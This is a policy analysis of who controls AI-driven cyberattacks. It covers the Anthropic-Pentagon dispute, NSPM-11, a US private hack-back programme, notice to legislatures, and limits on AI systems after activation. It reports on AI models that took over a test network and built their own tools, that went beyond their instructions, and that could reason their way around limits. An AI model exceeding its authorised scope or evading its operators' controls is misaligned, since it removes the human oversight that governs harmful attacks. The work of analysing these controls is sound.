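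Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The formal designation reached Anthropic the same day.

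The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March in a preliminary decision, described in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. She ruled for it again on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the statute. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic might have a backdoor into deployed models.

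The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would refuse authorised work, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also thought the law didn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

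The two rulings conflict less on the facts than the headlines suggested. Lin was largely concerned with the period after delivery, when Anthropic can do nothing to a model. The appeals court was concerned with training, because the company can build a great deal into a model before delivering it.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court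 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a company may have foreign customers or investors to please. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet. His refusal limited what an elected government could do in its own defence. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war.

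Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted something similar. He said its leaders stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Such a call would have loosened a ban, but a commander would still have depended on someone at the company answering. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

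The first argument for the supplier is that companies are ordinarily free not to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another company. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. A developer also knows how its model tends to fail, and if a government punishes one developer for warning about such failures, others may stop giving warnings.

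"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that Congress should decide, rather than the laboratory, the executive or the courts. This matters for a blackout because State A's own lawyers could disagree about whether causing one counts as force under the UN Charter, and the public would never see their opinion.

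A government should let a company refuse to supply a system, but should prevent it from disabling one that soldiers are using. If a company refuses before delivery, state A can buy from a competitor, build its own model or reconsider. If the company withdraws the system during a war, people may die before A finds a replacement. The government may end its contract with a company that refuses, but barring that company from unrelated business with every defence contractor, as Hegseth did, is punishment and isn't needed to keep control of the military.

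Conditions on a delivered system, such as Anthropic's two limits, are the hardest to place. If state A accepts such a condition, it should write the condition into its own activation rules, where its approvers can enforce it, so the supplier does not need to watch the operation.

### NSPM-11 and the private off switch

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, also covers AI systems on which American forces depend. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

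The White House also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its AI policies. This includes their work as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, and must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't define "pattern", so a company can't easily tell whether refusing the same clause in two negotiations would count.

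If the supplier of state A's air defence software could switch it off remotely, the company could use that power in a payment dispute. A foreign owner, or a hacker who stole the company's credentials, could also use it. An unannounced update, even a well-intentioned one, would make the approvers' tests and legal opinions out of date.

The rule also removes a safeguard that officials don't control. Suppose a faction in A's military seizes the system and prepares to black out A's own capital. A company that hosted the model could cut the faction off within minutes of a warning, but a rule like NSPM-11's would leave it no means of doing so. Requiring the government's approval would not help if the head of government were leading the plot. On a classified network the company had already lost that power, so the rule has the most effect where the company still hosts the model.

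It is less clear whether NSPM-11 forbids trained refusals. A model that won't plan an attack on its own country's voters does, in a sense, prevent that use. But the memorandum requires AI systems to operate within the law, and a refusal that the government knows about and has approved seems compatible with the memorandum. The wording leaves unclear, however, whether the approval requirement covers blocking a system's use or only changing the system. State A could avoid the problem by having suppliers list every refusal they train in, so that the approvers can test each one and accept or reject it.

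NSPM-11 still allows an off switch. Its definition of controllability includes the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so somebody in government must be able to intervene. State A could give that power to the independent body that runs its gateway. In the United States, the memorandum leaves accountability with commanders and agency heads. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warns in his part of the article with Nguyen that this arrangement works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

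### The Pentagon's other suppliers, and Mythos at the NSA

By May 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with several competitors. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, four of the eight companies with agreements on classified systems. In January Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms for all such contracts, so these agreements presumably contain them. OpenAI had reportedly negotiated a "safety layer" for its deal in February. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though Anthropic had just lost work to OpenAI.

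With eight suppliers, no single company can stop an attack by refusing. If each independently had a 90% chance of turning down an improper request, the chance that all eight would do so would be 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%, leaving a 57% chance that at least one would agree. Forethought's advice to use several suppliers protects a government against a corrupt supplier, but it also removes most of the protection that a principled supplier might offer by refusing.

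Anthropic's exclusion was never complete. In June 2026 several outlets reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed a single *Financial Times* report, and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* adds no separate evidence. According to the *Financial Times*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model and guide its use. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

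Other evidence supports only part of the story. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos in the spring. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some of the agency's staff had lost access to a newer version. So the NSA almost certainly had access to Mythos models. It probably wanted them for breaking into foreign networks as well as for defence, but that claim depends on unnamed sources in one newspaper. Nobody has shown that the agency used Mythos in a live operation, let alone a disruptive one.

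If the report is right, the engineers keep some influence even when the system runs on a classified network. They can't switch off the NSA's copy, but they might know how to adapt it better than anyone at the agency, and they can resign. State A should count such people when it works out who belongs to its controlling group.

### Private companies with permission to attack

American companies have long been forbidden to hack back against hackers who attack them, as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains. On 12 August 2026 Trump ordered a programme that lets vetted companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The rules are in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

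A company first signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. It can then propose operations, and other businesses can pay it to do so. Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts. It's unclear whether both must agree, because one clause lets each director approve operations for their own department after "coordination" with the other, which could mean consent or just a conversation. If a conversation is enough, one director can approve an operation alone, which is a much weaker check than requiring both.

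Operations likely to kill, cause serious injury or amount to a use of force cannot be approved, which would almost certainly rule out State A's regional blackout. A smaller blackout might be allowed, because the permitted operations can disrupt or destroy physical infrastructure and involve industrial control systems. If a fraud gang worked from a compound with its own electricity supply, a company could propose cutting it, and the safety of the operation would depend on whether someone had checked what else the supply powered.

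The choice of target could also go wrong. The programme covers foreign groups that are neither part of a government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some criminal hackers work part of the time for a security service. An attack on them would be lawful under the programme, but their government might treat it as an attack on itself.

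A company that discovers it has gone beyond what the directors approved, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop, limit the use of any data it collected and notify the government at once. If it comes to believe that an approved operation may kill someone, it must notify the government immediately, but the text doesn't expressly require it to stop. Both duties begin only when the company notices the problem, and a fast AI agent could finish the operation before then.

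The memorandum leaves large gaps in liability:

- It grants companies no immunity. American law on computer crime exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and the memorandum's wording seems intended to bring companies under that exemption. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026), in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, warn that companies may not be safe.
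- An American approval doesn't bind foreign prosecutors, so an employee could face arrest while travelling.
- The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum doesn't say that any of this money goes to a hospital or business that the company damaged by mistake, and it creates no right to sue the government.

Detailed operating procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October 2026. The government doesn't appear to have published them, and parts of them must follow a classified annex, so the public may never see the full text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the procedures mention AI. The memorandum doesn't mention it, but calls for officials to use "automation" to streamline the programme where appropriate, which could mean anything from sorting paperwork to screening targets. The published text doesn't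 prohibit a company from giving an approved operation to an AI agent, or require it to tell the directors if it does.

### When the company is the controlling group

A company could also decide on an attack by itself. Suppose a firm in state A trains the model, rents the servers and buys stolen access to B's grid from criminals. Its founder wants to punish B for seizing one of his factories. The controlling group might be the founder and two engineers with administrator rights, and any of the three could start the attack.

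If A had American law, this would be a serious crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional damage to computers, including foreign ones that affect American commerce or communications. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison, and an offender who knowingly or recklessly causes death can get life. B's criminal law would also apply. If the two countries were at war, the founder could also be prosecuted for war crimes. The International Criminal Court can try only people, so it could not try the company.

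The UN Charter's ban on force applies to states. If a company in state A attacked state B, A would be responsible if it had instructed the company or controlled the operation. Otherwise, B's main complaint could be that A had known about the preparations and failed to stop them, but governments disagree about how far a state's duty to stop such attacks extends in cyberspace. B may respond before it knows whether A was responsible, and if the commands come from A, B's leaders will probably suspect A's government first.

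All these laws apply only after the harm is done or someone discovers the plan. None of them requires the company to have a second approver, a lock or an outside inspector. They also require a person who intended the act, and that person could be hard to find if an AI agent went further than its instructions, as OpenAI's models did in the summer of 2026. A company's board could add internal checks, but its members may owe their seats to the founder.

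Whether a company can refuse its own government also depends on the country. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic and then chose to exclude it. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* reports that China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law in late August 2026, with changes covering the use of civilian resources and personnel. A Chinese firm holding a system like state A's might have little choice about handing it over.

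The August programme makes this more of a practical problem, because it gives lawful companies a reason to keep attack tools, trained staff and access to foreign networks. The government approves each target, but the company holds the tools, and an approved operation and a private one might differ only in their target lists. State A could allow such companies to connect to foreign targets only through a gateway that the government runs and an independent body inspects.

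## Notice to the legislature and its power to stop an operation

If state A followed American law, most of its legislators would hear about the blackout only after the power in B was back on. A few might be told beforehand, depending mainly on whether officials had called the attack a military operation or a covert action.

### What Congress would learn, and when

Section 395 in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* is the main rule for military attacks. The defence secretary must give the congressional defence committees written notice of any "sensitive military cyber operation" no later than 48 hours after it. Those are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. An operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

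- The armed forces carry it out.
- It targets a terrorist group or a country, and the United States is either not in hostilities with that target or has not publicly acknowledged them.
- Planners expect a medium or high level of collateral effects, political retaliation, unwanted detection, or intelligence gained or lost. The secretary can also add operations that don't meet this test.

A regional blackout in a country at peace with the United States would be very hard to rate as low on every count. Smaller steps are easier to understate, and the rating for retaliation comes from the operation's own planning documents. A company that attacks under the August 2026 programme isn't part of the armed forces, so the section doesn't cover its operations.

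Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires notice to congressional committees within 48 hours after the use of a cyber capability as a weapon, even in an acknowledged war. But it covers only capabilities that a military department has approved under international law. Read literally, it doesn't cover a weapon that nobody reviewed, which Congress should most want to hear about. Every quarter, the committees also receive the combined results of legal reviews and a briefing on recent cyber operations.

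Both sections exempt covert action, which has its own rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The president must report a finding in writing to the intelligence committees before the action starts. This rule includes covert action by cyber means, the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. He can also give no advance notice if he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and gives his reasons. Under an earlier version of the law, Ronald Reagan kept a finding on arms sales to Iran from Congress for about ten months.

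Congress therefore gets earlier notice of covert action than of clandestine military cyber operations. In 2018 it excluded those operations from the definition of covert action, giving up its right to be notified before such an attack rather than only afterward.

Suppose A's leader signs the order at noon on Monday, the power fails at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, and it returns at 1 a.m. on Thursday.

| When | Military operation | Covert action |
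|---|---|---|
| Months or years before | Quarterly briefings and review results. The intelligence committees should know of a foothold that spies planted | The intelligence committees should know of the foothold |
| Noon Monday, the leader signs | Nothing | The finding goes to the intelligence committees or the eight leaders, unless the president withholds it |
| 1 a.m. Tuesday, the power fails | Nothing | Nothing more |
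| 1 a.m. Thursday, the power returns | A War Powers report is due, if the blackout counts as hostilities | Nothing, unless the armed forces took part in hostilities |
| 1 a.m. Saturday | The section 395 notice is due | Exempt |
| After the quarter ends | A briefing covers the attack | The intelligence committees can demand documents |

Even the Saturday deadline is uncertain, because section 395 doesn't say when an operation ends. If A's team stays in B's network after the power returns, its lawyers might argue that the 48 hours have not begun.

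The president must report any significant new undertaking under an existing finding, and must consider whether the undertaking risks loss of life or serious diplomatic damage. A blackout risks both, so it should prompt a fresh notice even if an earlier finding already allowed sabotage in B. But handing the work of human operators to an AI isn't among the factors he must consider.

The committees have no veto, since nothing in the law requires their approval under the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091*. A legislator's objection can still change a president's mind. In 2004, according to press reports, the Bush administration scaled back a plan to covertly help candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, heard about it in time and objected.

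These checks also depend on officials sending the notices. In December 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat's *كلفة الحرب مع إيران تعقّد حسابات الموازنة الأميركية* reported that even Republicans objected to Hegseth's reluctance to keep Congress informed about the war with Iran, which was public knowledge.

### Whether a blackout counts as "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending the armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent, without a declaration of war. He must end their involvement within 60 days after the report is due unless Congress authorises it, although he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely. Even if the law applies to state A's blackout, the attack would end 60 days before that limit expired, so the law's main effect would be to require the report.

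The executive's argument for leaving such an attack out is that it puts few or none of its own people in danger. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration said the campaign wasn't "hostilities" because it involved no ground troops, no sustained exchange of fire and little risk of American casualties. In 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats that it said carried drugs, reasoning that the people on board couldn't hit back. The Pentagon also told Congress in 2011 that a cyber operation might not introduce any personnel into an area of hostilities, though it could form part of a larger operation that did. This reasoning fits an AI attack better than a drone strike, because A has nobody near B's substations and B can't shoot down software as it could a drone.

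Critics reply that Congress wanted not only to protect soldiers but also to have a say before the country entered a war, and B might answer a blackout by firing missiles at A's bases. The House committee that drafted the resolution said it had chosen "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was broader, and it meant to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Under the executive's test, the law also covers fewer attacks as weapons become more remote. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly had doubts too, and disagreed with the White House about Libya in 2011.

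The critics' reading is probably better for an operation that causes a regional blackout, which could kill patients and provoke a military reply, while the executive's is better for one that wipes a single server. But American courts have nearly always declined to decide such disputes, so the executive's reading usually prevails.

A president who denies that there are hostilities cannot use them as a reason to skip notice under section 395. The section uses the resolution's meaning of "hostilities" and lets the Pentagon skip the notice only when the United States is in acknowledged hostilities with the target country. If the blackout is too mild to count as hostilities under the resolution and there is no other fighting, the secretary must notify the committees.

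Voting to end the fighting is slow, and the president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A short operation may also be over before Congress can vote. Eleven days after the Caracas raid, the Senate set aside a resolution on Venezuela by 51 votes to 50, after Republicans argued that American forces were no longer in hostilities there and that the resolution therefore no longer qualified for a quick vote.

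### Germany's vote and the Netherlands' letter

Germany gives its parliament much more power over troops. Since a 1994 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, the government has needed the Bundestag's consent before sending troops on an armed operation abroad. A 2005 statute sets out the procedure, and the Bundestag can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency, the government may begin the operation and seek consent afterwards.

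The statute doesn't mention cyber operations. It applies to "armed" forces used outside Germany, and a soldier who attacks a foreign grid from a desk in Bonn is unarmed and never leaves the country. But the German government has said that the armed forces face the same legal limits in cyberspace as elsewhere. The court has also read the rule broadly. In 2008 it held that the Bundestag should have voted on German crews who flew surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war, although they fired at nobody. A cyber operation that causes a regional blackout would probably need a vote under that reasoning, but no court has decided such a case.

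A vote would ruin a secret attack, because the government's request has to state the mission, area and duration, and B could read it and close the foothold. A German leader who wanted secrecy would have to argue that the matter was urgent. In 2015 the court ruled, in a case about an evacuation from Libya, that the government needn't seek consent afterwards if an urgent operation has ended before the Bundestag could act, though it must inform members promptly. A planned blackout isn't urgent in that sense, but a government would be tempted to claim it was, because a 48-hour operation could end before the Bundestag acted.

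The Dutch constitution requires less. Under article 100, the government must inform parliament in advance when it uses the armed forces to maintain or promote the international legal order. Members then debate the government's letter, and ministers want broad support, but the article doesn't give parliament a formal veto. The government can inform members afterwards if there are "compelling reasons" not to do so before. Dutch governments have accepted that the ordinary rules apply to military cyber operations, so the article can cover one, though not an attack made purely in the country's own defence. For a cyber operation that is covered, secrecy would be an obvious compelling reason for delay.

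The Netherlands does have an outside check at an earlier stage. Before the intelligence services hack a target, an independent board, most of whose members must have been judges, reviews the minister's permission. A 2024 law replaced some of these advance reviews with supervision during the operation. Years before anybody proposed a blackout in state A, a board like this could have asked why the intelligence service wanted access to a power grid.

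### A proposal for notice within 72 hours

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper from October, proposed a notice rule for AI that can start a cyber operation without a person approving each attack. It would cover offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, which includes state A's blackout. Within 72 hours of authorising the deployment, the government would have to tell a legislative committee with access to secrets three things:

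- It has established internally who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment.
- Someone has assessed whether the expected harm is proportionate.
- These are the targets and the foreseeable side effects.

The committee could question the technical reviewers in closed session and would later publish a redacted finding. The idea is that a false notice is easy to write, but several people will struggle to keep up the same false story through repeated questioning. Malik and colleagues concede that they know of no direct test of this, and that legislators tend to neglect oversight that takes a lot of work.

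They compared six countries' oversight bodies and found a trap. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often keep them away from current operations:

| Body | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Intelligence and Security Committee | It can examine a particular operation on its own initiative only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over |
| Australia, Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
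| France, parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany, Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse some information |
| India, Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to secret briefings |
| United States, intelligence committees | They hear of covert actions, but not of military operations as such |

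Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive their notice today. That is slightly too strong for Britain, where the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider a current operation if the prime minister asks it to or the government volunteers the information. A British government could send the notice, but the committee couldn't require it to. As a check, a language model coded the same laws in three runs, which also found that only the American committees could receive the notice but matched the human coding exactly on just 53% of the entries. This support is weak, and Malik and colleagues admit that it doesn't replace a second human coder.

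They suggest adapting a Canadian rule that lets a minister block a review of an ongoing operation only by giving reasons, and only until the operation ends. Under a version of that rule, the committee would receive the order at once, but the minister could postpone the committee's questions.

The paper is less reliable on American law. It says that the Pentagon reports cyberattacks to Congress only in quarterly briefings, but sections 395 and 396 also require some notices within 48 hours. Its historical cases also show little about AI. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya followed instructions their programmers had written. The paper describes Volt Typhoon's methods as AI-driven, but the American advisory on the group doesn't support that.

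In state A, the deadline also comes too late for anyone to object. If the leader signs at noon on Monday, the notice is due at noon on Thursday. That is earlier than section 395 requires, but it is 11 hours after the power returns. A better trigger would be the moment when A's staff arm the system, which should happen well before activation. Malik and colleagues recognise that a government could avoid the duty by never completing the internal finding that triggers it, so they want the final law to tie the duty to the authorisation itself.

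### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has a chance to change these rules every year in the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, with a long set of rules on AI and autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

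- write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law, and add standards for testing
- require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- require records of the data and logic that a system uses to select targets
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

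The committee otherwise accepted lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It gave much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The command's job would include "operational employment", a wider role than the supply mission in the November memo on AutoWarCom.

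If these rules applied to state A's system, the target records and the repository would give legislators something to inspect after an attack. But if Congress copies the directive's definitions along with its review process, it could also copy the exclusion of cyberspace capabilities.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House bill's approach to military technology in general as friendlier to industry and innovation than the Senate bill's, which relies more on reporting duties and on limits to officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June after arguments about the Iran war (*Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, Roll Call, 2026). The full House passed it by 216 to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war (Lee, 2026, *House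 Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

Staff began merging the two texts in September. The law firm Holland & Knight's list of the main disputes, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), includes spending, Iran and shipbuilding but not autonomous weapons. That omission could mean the Senate's rules will stay in the merged text, or only that nobody was publicly disputing them. It is unclear from public accounts of the talks whether House negotiators have accepted the rules.

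By 4 December the bill was still not law. The day before, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had taken the first procedural step on a shell bill that might carry it, along with money to keep the government open after 11 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Thune said the text might come out that weekend.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, and their committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. The party will still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, to change the notice laws.

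### What could stop the attack

Legislators who wanted to prevent a blackout could try to cut off funding for the operation. Title 50 already forbids spending on a covert action without a finding, or on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. The dispute over Iran shows how a funding ban can fail. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) describes the Democrats' plan to bar money for offensive operations against Iran, except for self-defence, evacuations or a war that Congress had authorised. But the administration calls most of its operations defensive, so Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called the limit "a fiction, and everybody knows it's a fiction", according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026). His party could accept the limit once the Democrats dropped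 their attempt to end funding for the naval blockade.

The blockade was a specific activity, so nobody could rename it. A ban on blackouts should be just as specific, for example "no funds may be used to interrupt civilian electricity in another country". Congress could pass that in public without revealing any foothold, and it would be in force before anyone proposed an attack, so Congress wouldn't have to act quickly. But withholding money restrains software less than it restrains an army, because once A has built the system and gained access, the attack itself costs almost nothing. In the 1980s Reagan's staff needed millions to help Nicaraguan rebels, and they still got round a ban by using foreign donations and profits from arms sales. The ban on blackouts would be useful mainly because A's technicians would know that the order was unlawful.

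Congress could instead require the secretary to certify, before activation, that the order names its targets and that engineers have tested the exact version that will run. The certificate can stay secret, and the secretary would be answerable for a false statement in it. But the secretary, like state A's ministers, would depend on the engineers' test report and could be dismissed for refusing to sign.

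Auditors with security clearances can discover what the test report omitted by comparing the order with the system's logs and questioning the engineers separately. They would arrive too late to stop the first attack, but they might prevent another. If officials refuse to cooperate, Congress can withhold something they want, though this kind of pressure takes weeks or months. For example, the defence act passed in December 2025 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of the boat strikes.

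Prior approval is the only remedy that would reliably let legislators stop the blackout, and it is the hardest to reconcile with the American constitution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a one-chamber veto, and a committee's veto would have the same problem. Congress could require a full statute before any attack on a civilian grid, but the debate would alert B. In peacetime, the requirement would work as a ban. That may be acceptable, since a peacetime blackout would probably break international law.

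Presidents may also ignore a limit they consider unconstitutional. In May 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and barred spending on a transfer without it. Officials said that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl, and that the president's constitutional powers allowed him to go ahead. The GAO found that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a 1952 opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute. This gives Congress a strong legal argument, but a court is unlikely to rule on it within 48 hours.

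State A doesn't have to copy the American constitution. If the opposition's legislator is one of the approvers, that legislator can object before the attack without telling the rest of parliament. A could also have the notice sent automatically, so that it doesn't depend on the leader. When staff ask to arm the system, the gateway would send the signed order to a small committee and stay shut until the committee's computer returned an automatic receipt. The members would then have hours or days to object. If the leader went ahead anyway, they would already have the order and the names of everyone who signed it.

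## Limits, monitoring and recall after activation

Suppose state A's leader and approvers sign the order and nobody on the committee objects. They have agreed to a result, but the AI chooses the steps toward it, many of them only after it has explored B's network. If the approvers' authority ended when they signed, nobody would have approved most of what the system does.

A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how little an approver could foresee of what an AI will do once activated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in a well-protected imitation company network in every run they completed. Given an objective but no plan, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier test networks.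 A misconfigured router also gave them a shortcut that the testers hadn't intended. The network had no human defenders and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about a guarded power grid, but much better evidence that nobody can review the steps in advance.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that AI agents that combine intelligence for lethal attacks make human judgement ineffective. The agents break a commander's goal into sub-goals, reorder those as events unfold, and decide when to ask a person. At some point, the commander's intent no longer explains what happened. The paper concludes that armies can't justify using agents for this purpose.

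A blackout is easier to limit because the attack ends in commands to particular machines, and state A's gateway can refuse a command to any machine the order doesn't name. The approvers' choice would then still explain which breaker opened. Davidovic's argument applies more strongly to everything the AI does before it reaches that breaker.

### What the order should fix

The example below is a six-hour power cut to one air defence headquarters during a war, the narrow attack that A's lawyers could most easily defend.

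| Part of the order | What state A might write | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Breaker 14 and nothing else | The gateway, which rejects other commands |
| Effects | Power lost at the headquarters only, with no lasting damage | People watching B's grid, who can stop the system |
| Methods | Named networks it may cross. No copying itself, no deceiving outsiders, no obtaining its own servers or money | The gateway for networks, and training and monitoring for the rest |
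| Duration | Six hours from the first command. The order lapses if nobody uses it by Sunday | A clock on the gateway |
| Renewed consent | A list of events that require new signatures | The gateway, which waits for the signatures |

Effects need a separate limit because a correct command can have unintended effects. Opening breaker 14 might overload a neighbouring line and cut off a town. The AI's report isn't enough to detect this, since the AI may have misunderstood the grid. A could also check satellite images of lights at night. A large fault changes the mains frequency, which anyone can measure at a wall socket on the same connected grid, but a cut to a single site would change it too little to detect.

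The approvers should have to consent again if:

- the AI needs to enter a network that the order doesn't name
- the outage spreads, or the AI finds evidence that the target isn't what the order describes
- the reason for the attack disappears, for instance because B accepts a ceasefire
- anyone wants more time, a new target or a different version of the model.

The system should wait until the approver answers. If it may continue after ten minutes of silence, it could proceed without approval just because the approver is asleep.

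### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, had limits written into its code. It checked for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives and was designed to do no damage where it didn't find one. Its developers, widely thought to be American and Israeli, limited each copy on a USB stick to infecting three machines and set the worm to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

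The worm spread widely anyway. By September 2010 the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found the worm on its network, where it had done no harm. The limit on damage therefore worked far better than the limit on spread. The end date came two years after researchers discovered the worm, and by then anyone could download and study it. An end date is useful for stopping software that everyone has forgotten, but it won't help when an attack goes wrong long before that date.

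NotPetya had almost no such limits. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in June 2017. It wrecked vulnerable Windows computers wherever it reached them, and its victims included Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

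Stuxnet and NotPetya followed fixed instructions. An AI system might recognize that it had spread beyond its target to a shipping company's network and stop, which NotPetya couldn't do. But it could also reason its way around a limit that Stuxnet would have followed automatically.

### When a model goes outside its scope

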